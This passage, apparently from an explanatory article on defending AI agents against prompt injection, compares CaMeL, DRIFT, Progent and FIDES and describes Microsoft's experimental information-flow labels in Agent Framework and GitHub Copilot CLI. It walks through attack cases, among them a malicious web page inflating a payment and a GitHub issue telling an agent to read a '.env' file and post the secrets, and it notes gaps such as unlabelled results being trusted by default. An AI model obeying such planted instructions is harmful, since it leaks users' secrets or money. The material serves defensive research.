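Permissions may have to change along with the plan. An agent investigating a crash may learn only partway through that it needs to read a particular log file. Fixed permissions can also be both too strict and too loose. CaMeL's payment policy for AgentDojo accepts a recipient only from the user, which blocks payment of real bills, but it doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a malicious page could inflate the payment.

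Replanning creates a new danger because an attacker can also deceive the model that updates the policy, if that model reads raw observations. Xiang and colleagues treat this as the main research problem. They criticise Progent for it, and they think a determined attacker could mislead DRIFT even after it removes suspicious text. Chaowei Xiao is an author of both their paper and the DRIFT paper.

They propose letting a model judge changes without seeing the text that prompted them. In the sales example, the judge would see only a structured proposal to replace one address with another. A model could also write a short program to check each result. If the agent needs a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the right cell of a table and ignore the rest of the page. The system would ask the user about cases that remain ambiguous.

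Xiang and colleagues report no experiments on these proposals. A structured change can also contain a choice made by the attacker. The judge may rate the new billing address as plausible whether it came from real documentation or a forged page. Xiang and colleagues accept that using a model as the judge rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim instead to make easy attacks fail and successful ones require substantial resources.

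### What a channel back to the planner costs

People who prefer a complete plan can reply that every channel from observations back to the planner weakens the guarantee. With a finished program, a developer can list every possible call before the agent reads anything. Once the planner learns from the results, the guarantee depends on how much information the channel can carry and how the planner reacts. Even CaMeL has such a channel, because its planner sees censored error messages. Garby and colleagues' agent avoids this by repairing programs on made-up data, but that can't prepare it for unexpected changes to a service.

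The DRIFT results partly support this reply, since attacks succeeded more often once the agent could depart from its list. But they come from a design that relies on a model to approve the departures. FIDES shows that a system can let the planner read untrusted text and still enforce a strict rule on consequential calls. It guarantees that an observation can add only calls that pass the policy, whereas CaMeL guarantees that an observation can't add any call to the program.

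The FIDES guarantee therefore depends more on which calls the policy classifies as harmless. A complete plan would exclude an unplanned request for a web page, but FIDES needs a policy that classifies the request as a way to send data out.

Some channels give an attacker much less influence over the agent than others. Replanning after a trusted result adds none, so it should be safe as long as the labels are correct. A true-or-false answer adds a little, which may be acceptable when a wrong choice does limited damage. Free text adds the most and requires strict limits on what the agent can do next.

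### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft has released FIDES in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the feature is experimental and developers have to turn it on. Once on, it hides untrusted results from the main model by default, but developers can choose to show them and rely on policy checks alone.

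Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker's report tells it to read a file named ".env", which contains secrets, and post the contents as a public comment. If the agent reads the file, the system marks the conversation as private. The comment tool accepts only public information, so the system blocks the comment and can ask the user to review it.

The current version treats unlabelled tool results as trusted and public by default, so a developer who forgets one label could let an injection through. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled results should count as untrusted instead. The system can also be too strict, because an untrusted report that enters the conversation makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes the report.

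Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes further experimental support at GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The GitHub server that agents connect to can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, can track these labels and check some of its calls to that server, but it doesn't yet cover every tool or support other servers. Together, the labels and checks are meant to stop attacks like the one on GitHub agents in 2025 by requiring approval before an agent that has read both a public issue and private code posts publicly.

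Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attack. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the preview, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's email. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read anything it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without asking.

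The labels on GitHub are much coarser than this. If an employee copies an outsider's bug report into a private repository, the agent would treat the outsider's text as trusted.
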